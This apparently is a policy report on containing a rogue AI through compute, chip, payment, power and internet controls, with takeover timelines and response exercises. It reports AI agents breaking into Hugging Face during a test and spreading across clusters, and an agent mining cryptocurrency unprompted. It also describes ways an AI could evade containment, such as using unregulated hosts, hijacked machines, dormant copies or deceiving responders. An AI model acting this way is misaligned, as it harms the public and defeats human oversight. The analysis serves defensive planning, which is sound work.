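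Responding within an hour would be a large improvement on five and a half hours. At Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to controlling several clusters of machines, so a response that fast could have interrupted them early. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked, since OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from this incident. A page helps only if someone acts on it, so the duty to pause may matter more than the better monitor.

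If OpenAI stops one of its own tests by mistake, it loses some research time. A cloud provider that automatically stopped a customer's machines might knock a hospital or shop offline, so it would need stronger evidence or a way to shut down less of the customer's system.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. Developers would also have to report certain serious events, but only those that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, so it might not have counted, even though the sponsors cited it as an example. The bill also concentrates on developers, who can do little once somebody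 else has the weights.

### When the weights are somewhere else

If only the developer serves a model, every copy depends on machines or accounts that the developer controls. An agent that uses the model through a commercial account loses access when the developer closes the account, but may be able to open another under a different name. The developer can also stop all copies by taking the model out of service. This can still take days. Only a small group of OpenAI's own staff had access to the research model, yet the company took ten days from the July 19 alert to find and shut down the last version.

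If someone else has the weights, the developer's refusal has no effect. In a harmless example, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, where no outside company could block its requests. A rogue AI running its own weights on machines it owned or rented would have the same freedom. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of the models in the incident.

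The defender then has to repeat the whole shutdown at each host. A host may be able to see that a customer is using its chips heavily, but not which model they are running. It may want legal authority before it looks inside a customer's machine, and a host in another country may answer to different laws. If copies of the AI move faster than hosts respond, the defender falls behind. The developer can help by describing the model's files and typical behaviour, but the host has to carry out the search.

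The number of large hosts is manageable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues working with the research group Epoch AI, covers large computing clusters. In its data for early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%, and companies owned about 80%. These shares are approximate because the sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but they suggest that the US government could reach most of the largest clusters through its own law. By Sastry and colleagues' estimate, however, one copy of the AI may need only a few dozen chips, which many hosts too small to appear in such a dataset could supply.

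### Know-your-customer checks for compute

A compute provider can act faster if it already knows who its customers are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme, modeled on banking, in which providers would keep records on customers and report high-risk ones to the US government. The requirement would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover the development of the most advanced models without affecting other customers.

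*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes similar checks as part of a "Compute Pause Button", along with tracking chips after their sale. Both proposals are aimed mainly at companies training very large models. A rogue AI that already has its weights doesn't need to train anything and could stay far below the thresholds.

The American rules that took effect in 2026 have yet another purpose, to control Chinese access to advanced chips. The first was the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The bureau began to review certain chip sales to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. The chips include Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy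 for Advanced Computing Commodities*, and exporters must meet KYC and remote-access conditions. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must list intended cloud users who are located in, or owned by parent companies in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The second rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and covers overseas data centres that rent out computing remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. The licence requirement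 doesn't apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such customers above a set amount of computing. Someone who already has the chips can also need one if they later put them to that use. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates a little under 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. At three dozen chips per copy, that is enough to run about 20 copies of a large model.

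These duties could still incidentally help against a rogue AI, because a data centre that has to establish a customer's ultimate owner may notice that the customer has no real staff or business. But the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether a human controls it. A rogue AI renting through a company in Canada, for example, wouldn't trigger the licence requirement, however much compute it rented. The rule also doesn't appear to cover data centres inside the United States, since it governs exports and transfers abroad.

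Small hosts mostly fall outside the rule because they don't have enough chips to reach the threshold. Private machines have no provider to check who uses them. Decentralised markets, which match people who own spare machines with people who want to rent them, are harder to classify, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole, and strangers' computers may not count as one. A marketplace could check its users voluntarily, but Conway Cloud, the agent marketplace that takes stablecoins, advertises that it doesn't.

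The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export classification for model weights that was a possible control on the weights themselves. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so little changes in practice.

### Computing that nobody sold

KYC can identify the person who opened an account, but not an intruder who later takes it over. Taking over cloud accounts is already an established business for human criminals. In its *Threat Horizons* report of November 2021, Google looked at 50 recently compromised customer machines on its cloud and found that intruders had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. In 58% of the cases, they installed the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described intruders using stolen cloud credentials to run commercial AI models, which it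 calculated could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

ROME, an agent built by Alibaba researchers, similarly diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency during its training, without being told to. According to the researchers' report, *Let It Flow* (2025), their cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and they first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. They traced the traffic to ROME by comparing the times of the alerts with their training records. As with OpenAI's agents, the developers were paying for the machines, so stopping the agent's payments wouldn't have stopped the mining.

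Stolen computing shows up in the victim's account with the compute provider. A sudden rise in the bill is a warning sign, and a spending limit can stop the machines before the customer has looked at it. The provider can measure use as it happens, whereas a bank would see the charge only when the bill came due, perhaps weeks later. Spending limits won't catch an intruder who keeps to a small share of a large company's normal use, and they don't work on hijacked machines that the victim owns outright. The owner of those machines has to notice the missing capacity, extra electricity use or unfamiliar traffic.

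## Power, networks, chips and other physical controls

If a rogue AI runs on machines it has hijacked, or on chips bought by a company it controls, no compute provider can close its account, but someone can still disconnect those machines or cut their power. Physical controls range from unplugging a cable in one building to blacking out a country. Narrow controls do little harm to anyone else but require the defender to know where the AI is, while drastic ones require less information but hurt many uninvolved people.

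### What an AI needs to survive

Gruetzemacher bases his containment plan on five kinds of infrastructure he calls "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He orders them roughly by how much harm shutting them down would do to everyone else, with a power shutdown doing the most.

Gruetzemacher doesn't list any financial containment measures, such as freezing an AI's money, although he mentions that a deeply entrenched AI may control some. He doesn't explain why, but the omission makes sense for the emergencies he has in mind. A copy of the AI stops at once if its machine loses power, but it can run without income until its reserves run out. His framework also covers only catastrophic cases, in which the AI may be able to take what it needs instead of buying it.

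The omission is harder to justify for an AI that is still expanding through the market, where Denton's case for financial controls is strongest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, lists identity checks at online financial services, cloud providers and online job sites among the ways to slow a rogue AI's spread. Financial controls probably belong with these measures, because money affects how fast an AI can expand more than whether its existing copies survive in the short term.

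### From one building to a region

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident, which determines how much infrastructure is worth disrupting. Each class includes deliberate measures for an AI working against its overseers and automatic measures for accidental loss of control.

| Class | Against a hostile AI | For accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
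| 0: no serious disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
| 1: substantial restrictions | Cutting networks, shutting down computing clusters, disabling robots, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing |
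| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

Class 0 covers an AI running in no more than one data centre. Staff there can disconnect the network, which leaves the AI running but stops it from sending instructions or copying itself elsewhere. They can also cut the power, which stops the copies running there. Large data centres have batteries and generators for blackouts, so the electricity company can't reliably do this from outside, and someone also has to turn off the backup supply. Neither step erases the weights, so the AI can run again if someone restarts the machines. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown fairly straightforward technically as long as the AI is only in data centres.

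Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so shutting down two or three will rarely be enough. Authorities might instead switch off a cloud provider's machines across a whole region, or cut the network links in and out of it. Copies inside an isolated region could still reach one another, but they couldn't direct copies elsewhere. Hospitals, banks and shops in the region would lose the same connections.

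These measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI may have moved onto consumer devices or other systems that a Class 1 shutdown would miss. He also defines his categories without assuming that anyone can identify the AI's machines. He thinks indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, which is why he worries so much about collateral damage.

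He proposes that authorities use a class of measures when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what those measures would cause. Taken literally, this would mean waiting for the AI to do that much harm. It seems better to compare the harm the AI is likely to do if left alone with the harm from the shutdown. He comes closer to this when discussing Class 2, where he weighs the threat from the AI against the near-certain catastrophe of losing critical infrastructure.

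Engineers would have to build some controls in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from a system under human control. The robot's hardware would enforce this, so new software couldn't override it. He also wants large power systems to have a physical shutdown that hacking can't bypass, and to require two people to authorise a restart. He offers these as examples for experts to refine, and they would need much more technical detail before anyone could rely on them.

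### Finding the hardware

Barnett and colleagues point out that authorities can't inspect or switch off hardware unless they know where it is. In an emergency, authorities also need to know which machines the AI is using. A complete register of chips would show where the chips are, but not which customer's program was a rogue AI.

To find a rogue AI, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its network address and using tools that recognise AI-written text. This might be enough if the AI had spread to only a few data centres. If copies were running on home computers or a large network of hijacked devices, finding them could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

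The same paper grades possible controls by technological readiness. It gives a high rating to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, data centre inspections and continuous monitoring, meaning that they face no technical obstacles. It gives a medium rating to moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, because this would take significant effort. It gives a low rating to chips that can securely report their own location and to controls on consumer computers, meaning that they lack working prototypes or that important parts remain undefined. The grades are preliminary, and the one for location reporting now looks too pessimistic.

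Most work on locating chips aims to keep them out of China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker in a shipment can help catch a smuggler, but it doesn't provide a lasting record of where the world's chips are.

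Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026). She cited an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At 36 chips per copy, that would be enough to run 12,500 copies of a large model. The estimate is very uncertain because it has to account for undetected smuggling. Feldgoise explained that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

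Feldgoise and colleagues compared five ways to check where a chip is: in-person inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software and geolocation. They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and ping-based verification, a kind of geolocation, met all four criteria.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make the chip seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes delay-based checks as harder to fake than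 GPS. They are much less precise than GPS, but precise enough to help enforce export controls.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still thinks ping-based checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require location checks for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting whether someone had illegally diverted an exported chip. The options include ping-based checks and periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience,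 objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. A basic form of location tracking does exist for chip owners. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate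 which country the chips are in.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that it might be added to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach all three, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

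Location checks on chips would help only modestly against a rogue AI. Tech Policy Press published an objection to location tracking that applies even more strongly here. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the customer is human, so a rogue AI renting a lawfully exported chip in an approved data centre would pass every check. Like the November export rule, the bill leaves out data centres inside the United States. Its main benefit would be fewer powerful chips in places where no government knows about them.

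Stopping new chips from reaching the market would be a much broader control. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making advanced AI chips, which only dozens of factories can produce. Governments could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to check that a factory had closed. A moratorium would limit the computing power a rogue AI could eventually obtain, but it wouldn't affect chips already in use, and a single copy of the AI needs very few of them.

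### Screening dangerous goods

A defender who can't find the AI may still be able to stop it from obtaining something dangerous. Synthetic DNA is the clearest example. Laboratories order it from specialist companies, and someone could use it to make a pathogen. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. They can refuse an order that fails either check.

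Screening orders works whether the AI pays by card, uses stolen money or persuades a scientist to place the order, and whether it runs in a data centre or on a hijacked laptop. The company doesn't need to know that an AI is involved, because it would refuse the same order from a human terrorist. But refusing the order leaves the AI free to try something else, so screening protects people from one kind of harm without containing the AI.

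The main weakness is uneven coverage. Many of the largest suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July again called for requiring institutions that receive federal research money to use such suppliers. This kind of rule doesn't directly bind suppliers whose customers use private money. Gruetzemacher wrote in 2026 that there were significant legislative efforts on biological risks, but that it was unclear whether any had enough political support to become policy.

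Screening also catches known threats better than new ones, because a sequence that differs enough from everything in the database may not raise an alarm. Laboratories can make some DNA on their own machines without placing an order. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests monitoring the production equipment too.

### Shutting down grids and the internet

If a rogue AI has spread too widely for anyone to find its machines, a government might consider shutting down infrastructure that everyone uses. Cutting power to a region would stop any computers there without a backup supply, but many homes would lose power before a well-equipped data centre did. Gruetzemacher puts widespread power cuts in Class 2 because the loss of medical care, food and water would probably affect billions of people. Barnett and colleagues aren't sure that it is technically feasible to shut down an AI running on large numbers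 of personal computers. They list partial grid shutdowns only as a subject for further research.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines only extreme measures that could have global reach and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each burst would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines below.

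A single burst could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would experience a weak pulse. Vermeer estimates that the field would exceed 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, which gives 80 bursts if none of the areas overlap. Vermeer's rough range is 50 to 100. The world's land area is about 150 million square kilometres, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 bursts:

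15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per burst = 150 bursts

The bursts couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them. Even with this many bursts, the pulses might not destroy the machines running the AI. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, so data centres may be well protected, while the electricity grid is more exposed. The attack could cripple people's ability to respond and leave the AI running on shielded hardware. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate.

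Vermeer concludes that nuclear pulses may not be viable. If the authorities know which data centres or region to target, he thinks cutting the power there would be better.

He also looked at three ways to shut down the internet. None would erase the AI, and people would then have to organise the search for it without the internet.

- Routing: the largest network operators would stop telling other networks how to reach them, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all these operators at once, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
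- Domain names: the 12 organisations that run the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, would switch them off. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable option. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses could carry on.
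- Physical connections: workers would disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private links. Disconnecting the busiest sites could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks that cutting off the whole internet in time would be physically impossible.

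Vermeer deliberately excluded local measures such as splitting up networks and cutting power to data centres from his analysis. He expects them to be critical parts of any overall strategy, so his pessimism about global shutdowns doesn't extend to them. His argument strengthens the case for them, because if no country can stop a worldwide AI alone, governments have to rely on coordinated local and national action, which they need to plan before a crisis. Gruetzemacher also emphasises planning, but he was one of the peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, so his support isn't entirely independent.

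### Automatic and authorised shutdowns

Engineers can make a shutdown automatic or leave the decision to someone with the authority to order it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safe limits. In such cases the danger comes from systems reacting to one another too quickly. Separating them stops the reaction, and people can then investigate and restart them.

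A hostile AI would adapt to the interruption, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation instead. Authorities would first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks and infrastructure, with more senior officials approving each step. They would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the AI was no longer a threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants rehearsed this kind of decision. In four runs, they acted as the US president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

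The distinction is useful but hard to apply during an incident, because responders may not know whether the AI is hostile. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't worked out how they would tell. OpenAI's planned system for automatically ending severe tests spans his categories, because it applies a circuit breaker to agents that may deliberately evade controls. That seems sensible for one company's test, where a false alarm would do little harm.

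False alarms become a much bigger problem as shutdowns get larger. A circuit breaker that blacked out a country by mistake could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Gruetzemacher therefore wants a human decision at the highest political level, based on very strong evidence, before any Class 2 shutdown. He allows an exception for extreme cases in which the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond. He thinks companies and governments could install smaller circuit breakers now without much political difficulty. A breaker that fails should disconnect the system, so that an AI can't keep running by sabotaging the breaker.

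### Before the controls come off

Containment can succeed without destroying the AI. Gruetzemacher calls the next step threat neutralisation, which means removing the threat before restoring power or networks. If authorities skip it, the AI may start again when its machines do, leaving the problem unsolved despite the disruption of the shutdown. After an accident, neutralisation might only require disabling whatever let the systems trigger one another. Machines could then restart in a restricted safe mode while engineers checked them.

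A hostile AI could prepare for the shutdown by leaving dormant copies on ordinary devices, to resume when conditions improved. It might also deceive the people trying to remove it or persuade them to stop. Even a long period with no sign of the AI would therefore be weak evidence that it was gone.

Vermeer discusses two kinds of AI tool that might help. Digital vermin, as he calls them, would spread through computers and use up the capacity the rogue AI needed. A hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter/killer might have an advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to find computing power where it could. But an AI independent enough to win might also escape control, and restrictions to prevent that could make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks such tools are highly speculative but more promising than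 nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly for neutralisation, because they can't cut off an AI's infrastructure as quickly as a shutdown can.

The most reliable alternative is to keep the controls in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival. Every extra day of searching adds to the harm from lost power or communications, so the pressure to reconnect too early would be strong. He recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance. This would give responders more time to search and might make leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

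## Fast takeover and slow takeover

A lever works only if defenders can use it before the AI stops needing the input it denies:

detection + decision + execution < time until the AI no longer depends on the input

Detection lasts until someone knows that there is a rogue AI and which accounts or machines it is using. Decision lasts until a person with authority orders an input cut off. Execution lasts until the AI actually loses that input, which may be long after someone has blocked an account. How long the AI depends on an input varies. It might stop depending on a particular cloud provider within hours, by copying its weights elsewhere, but it will probably always need electricity.

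The Hugging Face break-in shows how either of the first two steps can fail. The decision step failed in June, when OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. In July, most of the delay was in detection. The alert came eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs within hours of it.

### Takeover and takeoff

A takeover happens when an AI controls so many resources or institutions that people can no longer stop it. This differs from a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* gives his ranges as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

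Bostrom models the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom analyses takeoff speed in terms of optimisation power, the effort going into making the AI smarter, and recalcitrance, how hard further progress is. He expects the effort to rise steeply once the AI does most of the work on itself, and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely. One critic doesn't think the argument for a relatively fast takeoff holds. Others measure takeoff by its economic effects. AI Impacts, a research project, cites Paul Christiano's proposal that in a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

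None of these definitions covers how quickly an AI gains power. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face server to several clusters of machines in under 13 hours without any takeoff. An AI could also become superintelligent in a week and then spend ten years building a business. Takeoff speed still affects containment because it limits how long people have to prepare. In a fast takeoff, according to the chapter summary *Superintelligence* (2020), humanity would have to rely on preparations it had already made.

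### How long each lever takes

The best-documented recent test of a fast financial chokepoint involved human thieves. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that they took most of it in about 20 minutes, starting at 4:05 p.m. New York time. Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) reports that a security researcher contacted the stablecoin issuer Tether at 4:38, and that Tether and its main rival, Circle, began freezing tokens less than 30 minutes later.

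By then, most of the money had left Binance. The company reported on November 3 that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. Two days after the theft, the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them.

The issuers could move this quickly because they acted on requests from Binance and the US government without waiting for a court order. The technical operation is the same with or without one. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Circle's policy until recently was to act only on a court order, which could arrive too late to matter.

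*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that giving issuers this discretion makes them highly responsive but raises questions of legitimacy for users who expect a neutral currency. One alternative is a board with delegated powers. During an attack on the crypto service Balancer in November 2025, the board governing Gnosis Bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, temporarily stopped major tokens from leaving.

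Freezes can also take time to carry out. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* describes a Tether freeze that took effect 44 minutes after it was started, and says that such delays let people move more than $78 million. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that at least 7.3% of the Tether addresses and 18.7% of the Circle addresses they studied were already empty when the freeze took effect.

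Bank reporting is much slower. The US rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, gives a bank 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. The bank must also phone law enforcement immediately about urgent violations, such as ongoing money laundering. If the activity continues, the next report is due 120 days after the previous one, according to ReVeal's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*. A bank can close the account sooner, but if it relied on the ordinary deadline, it could obey the law and still act weeks too late in a fast takeover.

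| Lever | Time to carry out | Time to get authority |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a card payment | Immediate, at the time of purchase | None if the bank's own rules cover it; complaints about spam sellers usually took up to a month to close an account (McCoy and colleagues) |
| Freezing a stablecoin | Under 30 minutes from the alert in the Binance case, including the decision (Chowdhary); a 44-minute lag in another (AMLBot) | Minutes if the issuer decides; possibly too long if it waits for a court (Weeks and Kharif) |
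| Filing a suspicious activity report | The report itself stops nothing | Up to 30 or 60 days to file; an immediate call if urgent (eCFR) |
| Suspending accounts and machines at a compute provider | OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its own test runs, including the decision, and ten days to shut down the last model version | Up to an hour under OpenAI's new rules for severe alerts; longer if a host wants legal authority |
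| Cutting power at a facility | Immediate once staff turn off both the main and backup supplies | Short if the owner agrees; participants in a US exercise had no plan for a wider shutdown (Smith and colleagues) |
| Restricting chip exports | Affects future shipments, not chips already in use | Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence under the November rule; the Chip Security Act would allow up to a year to require location checks |

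These times come from very different events, so they don't show which lever would work fastest against the same AI. But apart from chip controls, the action itself usually takes minutes or hours. The longer delays come mostly from finding the target and getting permission.

### What the AI already has

Execution can be slow even after a successful block, because money is both a stock and a flow. The AI's balance is a stock, while its income and spending are flows. Its runway, if all income stops, is:

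runway = balance ÷ daily spending

Suppose a rogue AI holds $50,000 and spends $2,000 a day on rented machines. If defenders block only its income, it can keep renting them for 25 days. If they freeze the balance, it may lose the machines at the next bill, which could come within a day if the provider charges daily or in several weeks if it charges monthly. If the AI needs ten days to move to machines it doesn't have to pay for, blocking its income would be too slow, but freezing the balance might work.

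A partial block on income is weaker still. If $1,200 a day still gets through, the AI's balance falls by only $800 a day and lasts about 62 days. Prepayment also weakens a freeze. If the AI has prepaid $30,000 of its $50,000 for computing, a freeze stops it from spending the remaining $20,000, but it keeps its machines for another 15 days unless the compute provider, the only party that can do so, cuts them off sooner. A block on income also warns the AI that someone has noticed it, so defenders should generally freeze the balance first, or do both at once.

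Some payments may also be in transit when the freeze begins. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. The business's payment service sends the request but gets no reply, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through with only the reply lost. After pausing the agent, the business therefore still doesn't know which payments have gone through or whether any more can.

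They propose a payment service that can settle both. It records each payment before authorising it. To shut down, it first puts up a "fence", after which it accepts no new records and gives no new authorisations. It then waits until each payment it has authorised has either gone through or become impossible. Call the list of recorded payments J, the authorised payments that could still happen R, and the payments that have happened E. Nandi and colleagues proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that after the fence J stays fixed and:

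R ∪ E ⊆ J

The list includes every payment that has happened or still could. Once R is empty, no further payment can happen. Accurate reports from the payment provider then show which payments on the list went through. The fence alone isn't enough, because a payment authorised just before it can still go out afterwards.

The researchers also built a working version and tested it against a simulated provider. It resolved 768 of 864 test cases, which put events in different orders, and correctly left the other 96 open. They haven't shown that a real payment provider would meet their conditions.

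The proof also assumes that every payment goes through the service and that the agent can only submit requests. A company could meet those conditions for its own agents. If one of them later went rogue, the company would know what it had spent. The conditions wouldn't hold for an AI with its own wallet. Some payments may still arrive after defenders freeze such a wallet, including advance payments for machines, so defenders should warn the compute providers likely to receive them.

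### A takeover in days

If a takeover lasts only days, a bank report due in 30 days is almost useless, and so is a block on income that takes 25 days to work. New chip controls come far too late. Defenders have to rely mainly on shutdowns authorised in advance, such as a provider's standing order to disconnect machines after a severe alert. A stablecoin freeze may be fast enough to help, but it won't stop machines the AI has already paid for.

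RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises suggest how badly an improvised response could go. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario with four groups of mock presidential advisers over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, an attack on vehicles, robots, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had established that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking control of factories.

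All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack before choosing a response, because the best responses conflicted. If it was China, participants wanted to prepare for a possible Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Waiting for an answer would give an AI more time to spread.

Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures make the decision quicker, but participants in all four runs questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and said it hadn't developed a plan for doing so. Some in one run pointed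 out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks needed to coordinate a response.

The findings are useful as a list of what experienced people felt they were missing, but the exercises don't measure how long real officials would take. RAND wrote the one-week gap into the scenario, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former government officials.

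European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. International negotiations were also too slow.

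Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found the same gap in companies' safety frameworks, which lack clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, set out when to escalate, and test these arrangements in regular exercises. Their report and both sets of exercises come from RAND or its European branch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate organisations would be.

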